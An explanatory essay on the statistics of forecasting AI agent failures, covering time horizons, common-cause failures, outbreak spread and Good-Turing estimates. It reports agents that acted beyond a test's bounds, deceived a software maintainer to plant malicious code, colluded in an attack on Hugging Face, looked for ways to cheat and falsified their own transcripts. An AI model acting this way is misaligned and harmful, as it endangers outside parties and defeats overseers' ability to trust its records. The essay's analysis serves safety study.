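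Zhao's own estimates support a more cautious conclusion. In the main analyses, Zhao found no evidence that the hazard falls during a task. Among the strongest models, Zhao found evidence of a rising hazard for all five in METR's original suite, and for three of the five that could be tested in the same way in the enlarged suite. But when Zhao used only the tasks in the enlarged suite that people had completed under timed conditions, there was no evidence of a rising hazard for any of that suite's ten strongest models.

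These estimates assume that hard tasks are equally common at every length and that a long task is like a short one continued. The same pattern would appear if tasks became harder for agents faster than they became longer for people. Zhao suggests testing agents on the same task at several lengths. The paper is a preprint, and Zhao states that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding.

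### How reliable the reported horizons are

METR read Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons off one fitted logistic curve, so the 80% figure is not a separate measurement. In a note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry showed how this can distort the results. Agents occasionally fail very short tasks, and a steep logistic curve gives such failures a probability of almost zero. Fitting them makes the whole curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and can raise the 50% horizon.

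Barry tested this on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, by changing all its results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the model's record had improved.

This may explain a result that puzzled Ord. Hamilton fitted a Weibull directly to Opus 4.5's results and found a shape similar to that of other agents, which Ord puts at about 0.6, even though the gap between Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons is unusually wide. With a shape of 0.6, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes instead of 27. Barry also found that a logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. That curve gives every model the same ratio between its horizons, so much of the gap for Opus 4.5 may be noise.

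Moss argued that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of equal length vary so much in difficulty. For the latest model in his analysis, probably Opus 4.5, he estimated a horizon of about 5 minutes for a randomly chosen task, compared with METR's updated figure of 42 minutes. A METR researcher replied that METR's curve already reflects this variation, because it is fitted to both easy and hard tasks. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got about twice METR's figures. The statistician suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated task lengths for differences in difficulty. Barry calculates that one in five of these length estimates is off by more than a factor of four.

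The 50% horizon is uncertain too. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and an author at METR (2026) had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR (2026) has since narrowed such intervals by enlarging its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and doubling the number of tasks that take at least eight hours. But METR's horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, so a forecast for an agent that fills in web forms can't rely on results from programming.

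### Common causes and effective sample size

Repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same outcome, so they contain less information than the same number of independent attempts. If the outcomes of any two runs have a correlation ρ, the variance of the average over n runs is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times larger than with independent runs. The effective sample size is therefore

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

METR typically gives an agent eight attempts at each task. If the correlation ρ between attempts were 0.7, the eight would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent attempts. The effective sample size never exceeds 1/ρ, however many runs there are. With a correlation of only 0.05, a thousand runs without a failure are equivalent to about 20 independent runs, which raises the rule of three's approximate upper bound on the failure rate from 0.3% to 15%.

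Engineers speak of common-cause failure when one cause makes several units fail. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the common causes were inputs that many programmers mishandled. Copies of an agent can also share a model, a faulty set of instructions or an excessive permission. Suppose each copy fails with probability p, and a share c of its failures come from causes that affect every copy at once. The chance that two copies both fail is then about

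cp + [(1 − c)p]².

If p is 1% and c is 10%, the chance that both copies fail is 0.108%, about 11 times what it would be if they failed independently. Adding more copies as backups hardly helps, because the chance that all of them fail never drops below cp, or 0.1%.

### Unsanctioned actions in a British test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran AI agents 122 times on a cybersecurity exercise, with open internet access and with the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some agents went beyond the exercise and targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

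| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

If the 19 actions had fallen independently among the 122 runs, they would have affected about

122 × [1 − (121/122)^19] ≈ 18 runs.

The actions affected only 10 runs. Part of the clustering comes from the difference between models, but the actions were also clustered within Mythos 5's 43 runs. Its 17 actions affected 9 runs, while 17 independent actions would have affected about 14.

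AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained effort by a single agent. Later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left behind, so separate runs were not independent. Some runs also shared a mistake in the instructions, which led agents to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution. But agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too.

Clustering changes the forecast for another 122 runs under the same conditions. If we expected 19 independent actions, the chance of seeing none would be e^(−19), or about 6 in a billion. If the 19 actions came from three independent episodes, the chance of seeing none would be e^(−3), or 5%. A clean second test would then be some evidence that AISI had fixed the problem, but far weaker evidence than if the actions were independent.

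The test conditions make it even harder to forecast failures in ordinary use, because AISI chose permissive settings to find out what the models could do. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

### An outbreak among agents

A larger incident began in the same month, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 used a shared message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research. The counts are approximate because the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

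Of the 1,200 agents that had found the message board, 58% joined the attack. Treating the agents as independent would give a margin of error of 3 percentage points, but that margin is meaningless because they were influencing one another. The attackers were also a few per cent at most of all the agents that OpenAI launched. A forecast of how often such attacks begin should count all of this as one outbreak.

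The agents' failures had common causes. Many agents were copies of the same models, and many of those that first looked for a way to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake. But the failure also spread, with more than 50 agents taking part within a few hours of the first message and more joining as OpenAI launched further batches.

A simple model of spreading shows why the size of an outbreak is so hard to forecast. If every agent that joins brings in R others on average, and R is below 1, one initial agent leads to an average total of

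1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

If each misbehaving agent causes an average of R others to misbehave, an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches an average of 2 agents when R is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When R is above 1, an outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of agents to reach. R also depends on how many agents are running and whether they can communicate, so tests of one agent at a time can't measure it. The number of misbehaving agents per test would show far more overdispersion than California's disengagements did.

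Anthropic investigated several other incidents, in which its Claude models had attacked real systems during security exercises, and reports that each involved a single copy that never tried to coordinate with others. From these incidents alone, a forecaster might have concluded that agents don't spread failures at all.

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 took offensive actions because it mistook the target for a simulation. It edited the record of a run to make it clearer that the target was not a simulation, and the model still took offensive actions, so this mistake was probably not the full explanation. After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for investigators to examine whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs, as The Decoder reported. If investigators could trace it, a forecaster could at least identify other models with similar training.

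### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

AISI had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way. A list of known failures can't include the next surprise, but it can provide an estimate of how often surprises come. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing, is

P(next failure is of a new kind) ≈ n₁/N,

where N is the number of failures recorded and n₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once.

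We can see why it works by removing one failure from the record and asking whether that failure would have been new. It would have been if the record contains no other failure of its kind, which is true of exactly n₁ of the N failures.

Suppose a company has logged 200 agent failures of 25 kinds, of which 8 occurred once and 5 occurred twice. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 8/200, or 4%, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 8%. If agents fail once in 1,000 tasks, the company should expect about 4 failures of new kinds in the next 100,000 tasks. The company can't tell from these counts how serious those failures will be.

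The estimate depends on how finely the analyst sorts the failures. If the company split one kind with ten cases into ten separate kinds, n₁ would rise from 8 to 18 and the estimate from 4% to 9%. AISI's 19 actions could count as one kind (acting outside the exercise) or as several.

Joint failures also distort the estimate. Suppose an outbreak added 700 failures of one kind to the company's log. N would rise to 900 while n₁ stayed at 8, and the estimate would fall below 1%. New kinds of failure would seem less likely, even though the outbreak had nothing to do with how many kinds remain undiscovered. To avoid this, the company should count the outbreak as a single failure.

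The estimate's most serious limitation is its assumption that the next failure will come from the same source as the earlier ones. If the company lets its agents send email for the first time, none of the 200 recorded failures could have involved email, so the 4% doesn't measure the new risk. A new model can also introduce risks that the estimate doesn't cover, even if permissions stay the same. AISI had also given earlier models internet access and judged the risk acceptable, but it acknowledges that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

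After such a change, the company could start a new log. At first it would contain no failures, so the Good–Turing estimate would be undefined. If the first ten failures were all of different kinds, the estimate would be 100%, which would only show that the log was too short. To learn more about the new system from the log, the company would have to wait for more failures.

### Incident reports and missing exposure

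Public collections of incidents can help a company recognise kinds of failure that it hasn't yet seen itself, but they rarely include exposure, meaning how much each system was used. The AI Incident Database describes the AISI case as 19 actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, without giving the number of runs. From that description, Mythos 5 appears 8.5 times as prone to such actions as GPT-5.6 Sol. Accounting for the number of runs reduces the ratio to about 7. If AISI had done 110 runs with Mythos 5 and 12 with Sol, the same 19 actions would have meant nearly equal rates.

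The number of runs also helps in interpreting the results of models that did nothing wrong, which incident reports usually leave out. The five other models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs combined. If those runs were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 7% on the share of runs with such actions for the group as a whole, so the clean record is only modestly reassuring.

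Pan and colleagues cite a new registry of agent incidents, but say that no repository yet records agents' failures in real use together with exposure, software version, tools and permissions. With such records, analysts could model agents' failures with the same models they used for disengagements.

Some developers and testers have begun to publish failure counts with a denominator. AISI's report does so, and OpenAI's system cards give misbehaviour rates from simulated coding tasks. Neither source gives a failure rate for customers' agents, because AISI's rates come from a deliberately permissive test and OpenAI's from replays of its own employees' work. The two also define failure differently.

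Even a count of tasks may be a poor measure of exposure. Suppose two agents each fail in 10 of 10,000 tasks, but one agent's tasks take six minutes and the other's take two hours. The first fails 10 times per 1,000 hours of work and the second 0.5 times. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring exposure in task-hours or tool calls. The choice of unit matters most if the hazard changes during a task.

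The record of failures must also be accurate, and an agent may be able to alter it. In the Hugging Face incident, METR estimates that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An operator that counts failures from such transcripts may miss some, and those missed will not be a random sample. Pan and colleagues recommend routing agents' actions through a separate checkpoint that the agents can't disable or alter. Records kept there would let the operator count failures without relying on the agents' own logs.
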